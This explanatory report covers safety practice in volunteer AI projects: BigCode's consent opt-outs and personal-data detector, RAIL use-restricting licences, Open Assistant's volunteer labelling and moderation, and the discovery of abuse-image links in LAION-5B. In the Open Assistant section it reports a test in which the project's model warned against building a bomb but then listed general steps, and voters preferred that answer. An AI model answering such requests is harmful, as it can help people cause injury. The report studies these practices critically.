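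A later commenter in the same discussion argued that open-source licences were not written to record informed consent. Medical and social researchers usually need such consent, which requires people to understand the likely consequences of taking part. Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, is about 20 years old, so it could not have been written with today's language models in mind.

The project answers that a permissive licence already grants broad permission, and that the opt-out gives developers a choice the licence did not require. Several NixOS volunteers defended this view, and one argued that people with strong feelings about how others use their code should express them when they choose a licence. The project also defends the opt-out as practical. Li and colleagues consider explicit consent difficult to obtain at this scale, and the reply from Hugging Face's side in *Opt-out form*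 called The Stack a "great practical middle ground" compared with companies that collect code in secret. The developer called this a false dichotomy, because the project could also have asked permission.

He is right that secret collection by others does not justify BigCode's choice. But the argument from licences is fairly strong for permissively licensed code. Someone who lets anyone use their work for any purpose has accepted that some uses will be unwelcome, and a software commons would be hard to run if each new use needed permission. The argument fails completely for unlicensed code, where an opt-in rule would have been more defensible.

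As a compromise, the developer also suggested that each repository include a file stating whether models may learn from the code, similar to the robots.txt file that lists pages search engines should skip. People could use the file without having heard of BigCode, and it might be copied along with the code. Hugging Face's side liked the idea and asked whether anyone would lead it, since finding someone to lead is the usual obstacle in a project that relies on volunteers.

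Handling objections also takes ongoing work. The later commenter claimed that more than 1,700 requests had accumulated on GitHub and that the earliest seemed to have had no effect. Nobody in the discussion verified this. If the claim is true, the 44 and 91 requests that BigCode reported were low more because of early cut-off dates than because few people objected.

### Finding personal data in code

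Developers sometimes leave passwords, access keys or e-mail addresses in public code by accident, and a model trained on that code may reproduce them. For its SantaCoder model, BigCode used an automated pipeline to search for e-mail addresses, IP addresses and keys. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues tested the pipeline on 400 files that the project had labelled itself (*SantaCoder*, 2023). The files contained only 34 keys, so each missed key lowered the measured detection rate by about three percentage points.

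BigCode needed many more labelled examples to train a better personal-data detector for StarCoder. It selected 12,000 samples of about 50 lines each. It chose over half of them because software had flagged them as likely to contain personal data, since a random selection would have included few keys. On Toloka, a platform for small online jobs, 1,399 people in 35 countries marked names, usernames, e-mail addresses, IP addresses, keys, passwords and identification numbers. They found 22,950 items.

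BigCode used these labels to train a small language model called StarPII. Before training StarCoder, BigCode ran StarPII over 815 gigabytes of data and replaced most of what it found with placeholders such as "NAME" or "PASSWORD". This took 800 hours of processor time, about 0.25% of what the training needed. BigScience had also built a tool for detecting names, but never used it on its dataset.

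### What an F1 score of 90% means

Hughes and colleagues report an F1 score of 90% for the detector. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are personal data) and recall (the share of items of personal data that the detector finds).

Suppose some files contain 100 passwords. A detector flags 120 items, 90 of them passwords and 30 harmless text. Its precision is 90 ÷ 120, or 75%, and its recall is 90 ÷ 100, or 90%. The F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ 1.65, or about 82%. A more cautious detector with 90% precision and 75% recall would have the same F1 score but leave 25 passwords in the data instead of 10. Recall matters more than precision for privacy, because a false alarm only deletes some harmless text.

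Li and colleagues report results for each type separately rather than a single score of 90%. The table gives rounded figures. Its last column shows the F1 score of pattern matching, which supports only three of the types.

| Type | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of pattern matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 98% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| IP addresses | 90% | 94% | 92% | 79% |
| Names | 86% | 97% | 92% | – |
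| Passwords | 71% | 96% | 82% | – |
| Keys | 62% | 81% | 70% | 7% |
| Usernames | 52% | 75% | 61% | – |

BigCode left usernames in the code because the detector was poor at finding them. For the other five types of sensitive data, the average F1 score is 87% if each type counts equally, and 94% if they are weighted by how often they appear in the test files. A headline figure of 90% is therefore a fair rough summary, but it doesn't show that the detector is weakest on keys. It misses about one in five, and a working key can let a stranger into someone's account. The detector is still much better than pattern matching, which missed half the keys and was correct in fewer than 4% of its alerts.

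The scores may also be somewhat too high, since they measure agreement with the paid annotators, who made mistakes. When Li and colleagues checked 300 files by hand, they found that the annotators had missed 15% of IP addresses and 11% of names. They dropped identification numbers because the annotators had found only about half of them.

### Why BigCode paid for the labels

Hugging Face paid the annotators $39,000, or about $3.25 a sample. On average, each earned about $27 for 3.1 hours of work. BigCode set the rate at $7.30 an hour and accepted workers only from countries where that bought at least as much as $16.50 did in the United States, where $16.50 was then the highest state minimum wage. Toloka waived its fees and gave free advice, so another project might have to pay more.

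BigCode paid annotators to do this safety work, even though it had hundreds of volunteers. Hughes and colleagues explain that the labels were on the project's critical path, so any delay would have held up later work. Few people join a research collaboration to search thousands of files for passwords, and the labelling took about 4,300 hours in total. If volunteers contributed only the estimated minimum, it would have taken up roughly half of their time on the whole project.

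Eighteen volunteers did take on a shorter task, inspecting samples of 300 file types to judge whether they contained normal code written by people. BigCode excluded 36 types as a result. Volunteers could stop after a few types without delaying the training run. BigScience had no way to pay contributors, so it could not have hired people to fill a similar shortage.

BigCode reused its StarPII detector for StarCoder2, and Hugging Face used it for *The Stack v3*, so neither had to pay for new labels. BigCode shares the labelled samples only with researchers it approves, because the labels show where other people's secrets are. Hugging Face ran StarPII on the training edition of *The Stack v3* but warns that some personal data may remain. It also published the full corpus, more than 110 terabytes of code, without this step, so anyone who trains on that edition has to remove the personal data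 themselves.

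## Licences that forbid harmful uses

Filtering and opt-outs change what a model learns, but they don't limit how people use it. To limit use, BigScience and BigCode both relied on licences that let people use and share a model but forbid listed harmful uses. The best-known family of these licences is RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses). Danish Contractor and colleagues set out the idea in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020). They wanted developers to be able to decide how others may reuse their systems and legally enforce those terms, as a complement to legislation.

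### How a RAIL licence works

The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL licence as one that forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose at least the same prohibitions. An OpenRAIL licence adds no other limits on use, such as a ban on commercial products. The group introduced the word "open" after BLOOM's licence came out, because people kept asking whether they could redistribute the model.

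BLOOM's licence (BigScience, May 2022) lets anyone use the model free of charge, modify it and sell products built on it, as long as they avoid 13 uses, which include harassing people, impersonating them and exploiting minors. Anyone who shares the model, including by letting others use it over the internet, must put these prohibitions into their own contract with the recipient. This duty also covers modified versions and new models trained on BLOOM's output to perform like it.

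A company that adapts BLOOM into a customer-service chatbot may charge for it, keep the modified weights secret and write its own terms of service, but those terms must include the licence's prohibitions on harmful uses. Copyleft licences similarly pass on a duty to share changes. BLOOM's prohibitions apply to the weights but not the training code, which BigScience released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

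### From the charter to a ban on medical advice

The volunteer-drafted BigScience charter commits the project to responsibility but does not mention medicine. BLOOM's model card is more specific, warning that the model's output "appears factual but may not be correct" and listing biomedical, political, legal and financial uses as out of scope. The licence turns part of this warning into a rule by forbidding users to use BLOOM "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation".

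BigScience says in the licence's preamble that some of the prohibitions are based on the model card, but the card probably didn't simply come first. The version that Pistilli and colleagues reprint is seven weeks newer than the licence and refers readers to the licence for the detailed list of forbidden uses, so the drafters may have revised each document in light of the other.

The model card and the licence also don't match. The card lists financial uses as out of scope, but the licence has no clause about them, so someone who relies on BLOOM for investment advice ignores the developers' warning without breaking the licence. The medical clause, by contrast, is so broad that a doctor who has BLOOM draft an explanation of a blood test, and then corrects the draft herself, may well be in breach.

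### What BigCode changed

BigCode released StarCoder under a revised licence, the BigCode OpenRAIL-M, which has 14 prohibitions. AboutCode's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement* reproduces the full text. The table compares the licence with BLOOM's.

| Subject | BLOOM's licence | StarCoder's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Forbidden | Forbidden as a substitute for professional advice |
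| Machine-generated content | Users must disclose it in any context | Users must disclose it in public contexts |
| Discrimination | Forbidden, even if unintended | Forbidden if intended |
| Policing, courts and asylum | No generating information for use in these areas | No fully automated decisions in these areas |
| Malware | No specific clause | Forbidden |
| Terms for the next user | The same prohibitions | The same prohibitions, or similar ones with the same purpose |
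| Model card | No duty to keep it | Users who share the model must keep it and document their changes equally well |
| New versions | Users must make reasonable efforts to switch to them | No duty |

BigCode mentions only the malware ban when it explains its changes to the list of prohibitions, but StarCoder's narrower rule on discrimination may matter more. If an employer's recruitment tool rejects older applicants by accident, the employer breaks BLOOM's clause on discrimination but not StarCoder's. The employer may still breach StarCoder's licence if the tool is illegal, because both licences forbid any use that violates the law.

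BigCode allowed similar prohibitions so that companies whose contracts already contain comparable terms could keep their own wording. This makes the licence easier to adopt, but someone has to judge whether two differently worded lists have the same purpose.

The duty to switch to new versions had been unpopular. According to the RAIL Initiative, some people read it as forcing users to pay for every update, even if the new version was worse. BigCode had good reason to drop the duty, but no other term dealt with old copies once the developers had fixed a fault.

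### One decision at release

A licence suits a project that cannot compel its volunteers, because someone with access to the download page can attach it at release and no volunteer has to do anything more.

Later projects can also reuse a licence's text. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image-generation model, adapted BLOOM's licence, and BigCode lets anyone copy or modify its version. This saves small teams a lot of trouble. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences. One said that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have required resources the team lacked.

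A free web tool has since made it even easier to create such a licence. Users tick the prohibitions they want, and the tool adds them to ten compulsory ones. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, counted 308 licences created with it in 14 months, excluding obvious tests. Bans on deception, illegal uses and malware were the most popular.

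A licence does need some continuing work if its prohibitions are too broad. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which introduces a general version of BLOOM's licence, advises users with a harmless but forbidden purpose to ask the licensor for an exception. The doctor with the blood test would have to write to BigScience's shared e-mail address, and people with the authority to answer may no longer read it.

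### Who could sue

BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a group that never became a legal entity. The licence also counts organisations that distribute the model as licensors, so Hugging Face could perhaps sue to enforce it, but a defendant could easily argue that Hugging Face was the wrong claimant.

Modified versions make it harder to tell who can enforce a licence. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and a stranger uses the company's version to harass him online. Mitchell is not a party to any of the licences, so it is unclear whether he could sue the stranger. It is also unclear whether BigScience could sue the stranger directly, or only the company for failing to enforce the terms.

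Mitchell compares this with a lawsuit in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that had bought Vizio televisions, was suing the company for source code. The charity believed a copyleft licence entitled buyers to that code. The case can be seen as a test of whether a licence can protect people who neither gave nor received it. Even if the charity wins, its argument may not help victims of harassment, because they have not bought anything.

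The legal remedies for a breach also vary by country. Pistilli and colleagues explain that a French claimant must choose between breach of contract and copyright infringement, while German courts have been willing to treat breaches of open-source licences as infringement. Many remedies also depend on a valid copyright claim, and it is uncertain how copyright applies to AI systems. BigCode therefore wrote its licence as a contract as well as a copyright licence, and users must click to accept it before downloading the model. This is a sensible precaution, although someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have accepted the licence.

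BigCode is also better able to go to court. Hughes and colleagues report that ServiceNow and Hugging Face set up the project through a formal research agreement, so two companies with legal staff back it. But suing over a model they give away would cost them money and probably earn them none.

### Who would notice a breach

Before anyone can sue, someone has to discover the breach. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for this as "severely lacking". Software can detect that a company's product contains a model under a RAIL licence, but it is much less able to show how the company uses the model. Fingerprints hidden in a model or watermarks in its output might one day help to trace harmful text to its source. McDuff and colleagues also suggest a public forum where people could report violations, but this would add to volunteers' ongoing work.

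Both licences reserve the right to remotely restrict a violator's use of the model. This right is nearly useless for downloaded weights, and BigCode acknowledges that StarCoder has no built-in mechanism for exercising it.

According to McDuff and colleagues, none of the clauses had come before a court by May 2025. The researchers also describe no warning or takedown based on one, though a private letter would leave no public record. They have a reason to look for successes, since McDuff and Contractor helped propose these licences.

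The RAIL Initiative replies that the prohibitions deter people even if nobody enforces them, because enforcement is always possible. This is plausible for a company with a legal department and a reputation to protect. An anonymous harasser has much less to fear from an informal group that would struggle to identify him. The drafters concede that the prohibitions alone may not prevent misuse.

Pistilli and colleagues hope that the prohibitions will become community norms. Most software companies already respect copyleft and permissive licences, usually without a lawsuit. But courts have upheld those licences, and missing source code or a missing copyright notice is fairly easy to prove. A norm against using a model to deceive people will be harder to sustain if most breaches stay hidden.

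### The objection that software should serve any purpose

The free-software movement defines free software by four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to redistribute it and to distribute modified versions. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source also rules out licences that forbid use in particular fields. A RAIL licence that forbids even one use meets neither definition. BigCode accepts that its licence is not open source by the Initiative's definition, and AboutCode classifies it as "Proprietary Free".

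There are practical reasons for the principle. Modern software combines many components, and a developer cannot realistically check a separate list of forbidden uses for each one. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that a product built from several RAIL-licensed parts will probably have to follow the strictest set of terms. They also acknowledge that developers who depend on code under the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, may be unable to use an OpenRAIL licence.

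Another reason to allow use for any purpose is that developers have no special authority to decide which uses are wrong. BLOOM's licence, for example, bans illegal uses, so a journalist who uses the model to write an article that her country's censors have outlawed breaches the licence, although few BigScience volunteers would have wanted to stop her. Any-purpose licences avoid such cases by leaving the question to the law and to users' own judgement. But developers can also appeal to freedom of use to excuse indifference to harm, as some developers of face-swapping software did.

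Supporters answer that without such a licence, a model may not be released at all. Researchers who worry about misuse often can't afford custom legal agreements, so McDuff and colleagues think they end up choosing between publishing without restrictions and not publishing. The developers they interviewed said they wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. The supporters' argument is good if a team would otherwise have kept its model private, but four interviews can't show how often that happens.

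Another reply is that legislation moves slowly and cannot take account of each model's weaknesses. A translation system that makes many mistakes may be fine for holiday reading but dangerous for medical documents. Its developers know this before any regulator does, and they can use a licence to forbid the dangerous uses. However, they could give the same warning in a model card without restricting use. The licence improves on the card only if users believe it could be enforced, or if they take a contract more seriously than advice.

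Developers can choose whether to use these licences, as supporters point out, but people who build on the model later must pass the prohibitions on. McDuff and colleagues report that some developers value the word "open" in OpenRAIL because it suggests that people can treat the model much like open-source code. The objectors are right that the word is misleading if a reader takes it to mean "for any purpose".

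### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative began drafting a separate definition for AI partly because RAIL licences were spreading, according to McDuff and colleagues. It used co-design, with facilitators who were meant to give every participant an equal hearing. Karsten Wade, writing for All Things Open in October 2024, thought this was a reasonable way to build trust but insisted that the Initiative also respect rough consensus. He named Sam Johnston, Amanda Brock and Steve Pousty as recent critics of the definition's second release candidate but did not describe their objections. He warned that a few dozen dissenters can be a sign of serious problems in an open-source project.

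The Initiative released version 1.0 later that year. It kept the four freedoms, so a model with forbidden uses cannot qualify. Developers must also publish the weights, the code for training and evaluating the model, and the training data where possible, with exceptions for material such as personal data. The Initiative uses "open weights" for models released without restrictions but also without code or data. The term usually also covers models with restrictions, such as BLOOM.

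As a result, a permissive licence is necessary but not sufficient. StarCoder fails because of its licence, even though the public can download its training data. Many models under Apache 2.0 or the equally permissive MIT licence fail because their developers publish little besides the weights. The second failure may be worse for a volunteer project concerned about safety, because outsiders can't check the data.

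### How many models use these licences

McDuff and colleagues counted licences on Hugging Face in both their studies. The shares in the table refer to models that have a licence.

| Date | Models with RAIL licences | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | about 79,000 | 12.1% |

The 2025 number is the reported share multiplied by the almost 650,000 licensed models. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, and the number of models did grow, but the share had halved since January 2024. A change of definition is unlikely to explain the fall, because the 2025 study used a broader definition. It treats all licences with forbidden uses as RAIL licences, whereas the earlier study counted 3,566 models under Meta's Llama 2 licence separately. Over the same period, conventional open-source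 licences reached 61.5%.

These numbers are a poor measure of how many developers chose a RAIL licence after thinking about misuse. Text-to-image models were the most common type to carry one in January 2024, largely because of Stable Diffusion. Its licence requires anyone who shares an adapted version to keep the prohibitions, so thousands of hobbyists may have adopted a RAIL licence only because they had to. The share of RAIL licences may likewise have dropped because developers moved on to adapting models with permissive licences, such as Alibaba's Qwen and those of the French company Mistral. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by number of downloads in January 2024.

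### Projects that chose permissive licences

Several developers have switched between licences that forbid harmful uses and licences that don't. Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL licence to an open-source one and back again. DeepSeek forbade some uses of its V3 model in the licence but released its later R1 model under the MIT licence. McDuff and colleagues think such reversals reflect uncertainty about clauses that are neither standardised nor tested in court, although they do not quote an explanation from either developer.

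The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a text dataset, under its own ImpACT licence, which forbids certain uses. It later moved Dolma to a permissive data licence so that it could release OLMo, the language models it trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. A prohibition on a dataset can therefore limit how developers license any model they train on it.

As a middle course, Microsoft releases the weights of its Phi models under an open-source licence, but the accompanying guidance tells users to comply with the law and to think carefully before using the models where mistakes could do serious harm. Users who ignore this advice do not lose their right to use the model. Breaches of a RAIL licence are so hard to detect that the practical difference may be small for a volunteer project with no lawyers. Under Microsoft's approach, the project's users would also be free to combine the model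 with any other open-source software.

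## Safety labelling by volunteers in Open Assistant

A licence does not change how a model behaves. Open Assistant tried to shape that behaviour by having volunteers write, label and rank the conversations used to train a chat assistant. Its founders wanted an open alternative to ChatGPT. Stanley (2023), a contributor, had worked on it for four months when the project released its first dataset and models on 15 April 2023.

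Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that over 13,500 volunteers helped produce 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings. The message count includes 8,576 machine-written messages and 52,159 unanswered opening prompts. Completed conversations contain 92,365 messages. The project also advertised more than 600,000 "data points", which is roughly the sum of the messages and ratings. Hahn repeats this number in *OpenAssistant*.

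Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann founded the project and, according to The Decoder, led a team of more than 20 people, including moderators. Redmond AI supplied the computing power for training the models, and Stability AI and Hugging Face supplied it for running them. LAION, the association that organised the project, gave legal advice and acted as the website's official contact. The volunteers were unpaid but earned points and places on a leaderboard.

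### The written guidelines

The project team issued guidelines for every task. LAION's *Guidelines* list no author. Anyone could propose changes on GitHub or rate each rule in a survey, but only people with access to the project's repository could accept changes.

The rules drew on informed consent. A volunteer writing as the assistant was supposed to explain the dangers of a risky request in fields such as medicine, law or chemistry, rather than refuse whole categories of question. Prohibited content included encouragement of violence, private details about other people, and anything illegal in Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States or the volunteer's own country. Volunteers who had reason to suspect that a user intended self-harm also had to withhold information that could help the user do it.

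Prompt writers were not allowed to "jailbreak" the assistant (persuade it to ignore its restrictions) or to ask for things it could only refuse. This kept harmful material out of the dataset and saved the moderators work. It probably also left the dataset with few examples of good refusals, which a model needs to learn when to refuse.

### From first draft to moderator

An Open Assistant volunteer might write a prompt asking which painkillers are safe to combine. Writing prompts was so popular that the project chose which ones to continue by lottery, and other volunteers also had to approve a prompt before anyone could answer it. Several people might then each write a reply as the assistant, and other volunteers would review those replies. When the final paper appeared, the project's settings called for three reviews of each message.

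Reviewers first judged whether each message was spam. They then checked whether it broke the guidelines, using separate labels for hate speech, sexual content, personal data, the wrong language and inappropriate messages. There was no single label for toxicity. Reviewers could also rate a message on five-point scales, including one from rude to polite and one from violent to harmless.

If several people marked a message as spam, the software removed it. Messages labelled for other breaches went to a human moderator, and the project stored the ratings for later use. Volunteers could also report a message directly to the moderators. The moderators had a private list, called the "Trollboard", that ranked users by the complaints and negative labels they had received.

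Moderators made the final decision on which messages to keep, and could delete any message, or everything a user had written, at their discretion. They could therefore keep a reply that reviewers had labelled as hate speech or remove one that reviewers had approved. Köpf and colleagues describe no procedure for appealing against a deletion.

Some volunteers broke the guidelines by pasting in answers from ChatGPT. The team banned people it caught and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". This search may have led the team to punish some volunteers for following the guidelines, which told them to warn users that, as a language model, the assistant could be wrong about high-risk topics.

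Köpf and colleagues checked the moderation by running Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 74,781 messages in five languages. Deleted messages had an average toxicity score of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for those the project kept, so the moderators and reviewers were clearly not deleting messages at random. But the project kept about 20 times as many messages as it deleted, so the kept messages account for around four fifths of the total toxicity score. Much of this may come from tiny scores on harmless messages, but Köpf and colleagues report no manual check that would show whether it does. Detoxify also can't be relied on to flag harmful advice that is politely worded, such as a reply recommending a dangerous combination of painkillers.

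### Merging the rankings

When a message had two or more replies, volunteers ranked them from best to worst. Their guidelines were to put accuracy and helpfulness first and to mark down replies without adequate warnings.

Volunteers often disagreed, so the project combined their rankings using a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. The method compares replies two at a time, counting how many people prefer each. It then accepts the majority preferences one by one, starting with the largest majority, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

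Suppose nine volunteers rank replies A, B and C. Four prefer A to B to C, three prefer B to C to A, and two prefer C to A to B.

| Majority | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7–2 | Accepted |
| A over B | 6–3 | Accepted |
| C over A | 5–4 | Dropped |

The first two majorities already put A ahead of C. Accepting the third, in which five of the nine volunteers preferred C to A, would create a cycle where each reply beats one of the others and loses to the other. The method therefore drops the third majority, and the final order is A, B, C. Any order would have overruled at least one majority, and this one overrules the smallest.

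In practice, the settings at the time of the final paper called for only three rankings and at most two replies to each message, although the project had changed its settings along the way. With two replies, ranked pairs is just a majority vote. With three replies and three volunteers, a circle can arise only if every majority is 2–1, so their sizes give no reason to drop one rather than another.

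A majority vote is also a poor way to catch a danger that only one person notices. If a pharmacist saw that a reply recommended a harmful combination of drugs, but two other volunteers liked its clear explanation, the reply would win 2–1. Under BigScience's consensus rule, the group would have had to address her concern because of her expertise. In Open Assistant, she could report the reply, but a moderator would then have to understand the problem.

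### A young and mostly male group

The team surveyed contributors through an announcement on Discord, the chat service where the community met. The first version of the paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations* by Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), gives results for 226 people. Of these, 201 were men, 10 were women, 5 identified as non-binary or other, and 10 preferred not to answer. The median age was 26. The team asked for country of origin but not ethnicity.

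The final paper describes 89.1% of "the annotators" as male, based on 270 survey responses from about 2% of the volunteers. The survey does not support a claim about all annotators, because people who rarely used Discord or were not comfortable in English were less likely to answer, and active contributors were probably more likely to. The true share of women could be higher or lower, but a balanced group would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

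This matters for labels of harm because each message had only three reviewers. If women made up the same share of reviewers as of the 226 respondents, and the software assigned reviews at random, about 87% of messages would have had no female reviewer. Three young men may agree that a joke about women is merely rude, and the dataset would record their agreement with no sign that other people might have called it hate speech. Age could also matter, since someone in their twenties may be slower to recognise a message that would help a fraudster deceive a pensioner.

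These examples are hypothetical. Nobody in the project measured whether men and women, or younger and older people, labelled the same messages differently. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset probably reflects the contributors' values, especially those of the few people who did a large share of the work. The final paper suggests constraining conversations more as a partial remedy, for example by choosing the topic from a random Wikipedia page. This would broaden the range of topics, but the same people would still decide what counted as harmful.

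The written guidelines may have reduced the problem a little, because they told reviewers to set aside their personal beliefs and defined hate speech as prejudice against groups protected by law. However, reviewers still had to decide whether a particular message was prejudiced, and the law differs between the countries on the list.

### Tests of the 2023 models

The team trained assistants based on the Pythia (EleutherAI), LLaMA (Meta) and Falcon families of language models. Some learnt only from the volunteers' conversations, or from those conversations mixed with other datasets. Others were also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict how people would rank replies and the assistant is then adjusted to produce replies that this model scores highly.

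RLHF raised the LLaMA-based assistant's score for chat quality but lowered its score for programming. Köpf and colleagues suspect the results were mixed partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, whereas OpenAI had used rankings of a model's own replies. If so, the safety judgements had the same weakness, since volunteers had little chance to mark down mistakes that only a model makes.

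The final paper compares the assistants on four sets of benchmarks, none of them specific to safety. The first version reports a more revealing result from April 2023, when visitors to the project's Discord server and social media compared answers from a Pythia-based assistant with those of GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the Open Assistant model 48.3% of the time.

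One of the 22 prompts asked how to build a bomb. GPT-3.5 refused to answer. The Open Assistant model advised against it but then listed some general steps, and voters preferred its answer by 219 to 86. GPT-3.5 also declined to say who would win a street fight between Joe Biden and the podcaster Joe Rogan, and voters preferred the Open Assistant model's answer by 188 to 70.

The voters may have disliked refusals, or found the bomb instructions too vague to be dangerous. A single answer is also weak evidence of how often the model would help with a harmful request. The model had been trained on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-generated instructions, as well as the volunteers' work. But warning first and then helping resembles the approach in the guidelines for risky topics. Training a model on votes like these would reward it for answering the question about the bomb. Köpf and colleagues left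 the study out of the final paper.

They also advised people to use the models only for academic research, because the models might behave unsafely. This is hard to reconcile with the release, which Hahn reports had the slogan "Conversational AI for everyone" and came with a public chatbot. The models that weren't based on LLaMA had an Apache 2.0 licence, so for those models the advice was no more binding than the warnings in a model card.

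### Why the project ended

Kilcher announced the end of Open Assistant in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team considered the dataset a success but could no longer justify the work of running the servers and the moderation teams.

Some followers were angry that they had heard so little. In a GitHub post titled *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita blamed weak leadership and complained that important news appeared on Discord, where most supporters would never see it. Someone replying for the team explained that the founders all had jobs, companies or other projects, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to contribute or take over the management. They invited anyone who wanted to revive the project to get in touch. Another user wrote on GitHub that many contributors had lost interest after doing a lot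 of work.

These accounts are compatible. Open Assistant divided labelling into tasks that took a few minutes, so volunteers could leave at any time without wasting their earlier work. Moderation and server maintenance are harder to divide this way because someone has to be available for as long as the site accepts messages. That work needed a few people willing to stay on, and having thousands of volunteers willing to label a few replies did not meet that need.

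### The dataset after the project

The team released a final dataset, oasst2, after the announcement. The project's GitHub change log lists it as available on 6 January 2024, and LAION links to the copy on Hugging Face. Willison reports that other teams had used the project's data to train their own models by October 2023, but he does not name them.

Open Assistant's data has an advantage over The Stack on consent. Köpf and colleagues say that users knew they were contributing to a public dataset, whereas BigCode collected code first and let its owners object later. The user who described the loss of contributors also claimed that the dataset contains no copyrighted material and has "100% consent". This claim is too confident, because the team could not catch everyone who copied text from elsewhere.

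The project published many of its labels with the messages and released the messages it filtered out as spam in a separate file. Developers who reuse the data can therefore set a stricter limit on violence or rudeness than Open Assistant did. They can also recruit a more varied group to label the messages again, which would take much less work than collecting new conversations.

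## Illegal images in the LAION-5B dataset

The non-profit association LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) released LAION-5B on 31 March 2022, before it organised Open Assistant. The dataset was far larger than Open Assistant's and contained 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with a caption for each. In December 2023, a researcher at Stanford University reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and LAION withdrew the dataset.

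LAION had little money and had asked the public for donations to build a dataset of this size. In the release post, *LAION-5B* (2022), Beaumont calls LAION a "grassroots community" and invites readers to join through Discord. Christoph Schuhmann led the project. Nine of the 16 people who signed the accompanying paper listed an affiliation other than LAION, mostly universities and research centres. Three sponsors, Hugging Face, Stability AI and doodlebot, supplied the computing power. Stability AI also became the dataset's best-known user by training its Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it.

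### How LAION collected and tagged the links

OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, on 400 million captioned images that it kept private. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset built to give other researchers something comparable. The team started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted the images that had a written description. About 300 cheap rented machines downloaded the pictures. The team then used CLIP to compare each picture with its description and removed the poor matches, which made up about 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

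LAION published only the links, captions and some measurements. Anyone who wants to train a model on the dataset has to download the images, and so possesses whatever the links lead to.

The team kept offensive images so that researchers could study them, and scored every image for how likely it was to be unsafe. About 3% counted as "not safe for work", and users could choose to leave these out. The team tried to filter out illegal images by using CLIP to remove pictures that resembled descriptions of them.

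The detector behind the scores agreed with human labels on 96% of a 3,000-image test set. If it missed 4% of the unsafe images in the full dataset, about seven million of them had no warning tag. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that harmful images would probably get through, and told users not to rely on the tags to create a truly safe version.

They also strongly recommended that people use LAION-5B only for academic research. Commercial developers had little reason to take this advice seriously, because the licence on the links did not require it and the same paper presents Stable Diffusion, a model anyone could download, as evidence that the dataset works.

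### Warnings before the Stanford study

Critics had examined LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset, within weeks of its release. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) reported that ordinary words such as "aunty" returned pornography, including images of rape, in LAION's own search tool. To check whether the search tool was at fault, they also looked at the data directly. Of the 34,516 entries with "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, in the caption, 11,782 had a term from a short list of sexual words in the caption or link. LAION's safety flag marked 164 of these 11,782 entries as unsafe and 9,327 as unlikely to be unsafe.

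The word list was crude and included "hot" and "adult", which also appear in harmless captions, so the flag was not always wrong when the two differed. But this seems unlikely to explain most of such a large gap. LAION trained a new detector for LAION-5B and continued to tag most unsafe images instead of removing them.

LAION's leaders also knew that some of the links might lead to illegal images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a Discord message from 2021 in which Richard Vencu, the lead engineer, wrote that the team had tried to remove such links but could not guarantee it had found them all. In August 2022, a user reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, where LAION hosted the files. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that he had removed it because of its caption.

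The AI researcher Alex Champandard noticed this exchange and complained publicly about the seven-month delay. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM in the dataset and had found none. She was probably right about the search, but few of the people searching could have recognised or confirmed such material lawfully.

### The Stanford study

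Champandard took his concerns to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of online technology. David Thiel, its chief technologist, began work around September 2023. He told Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that the first sample produced no matches.

Thiel relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He submitted links, and the service fetched and checked the pictures, so nobody at Stanford had to download or view them. He recalled that it accepted five links a second by default. At that rate, checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years. He therefore started with the entries tagged by LAION as most likely to be unsafe, and used the first confirmed matches to choose where to look next. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of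 CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that he examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset.

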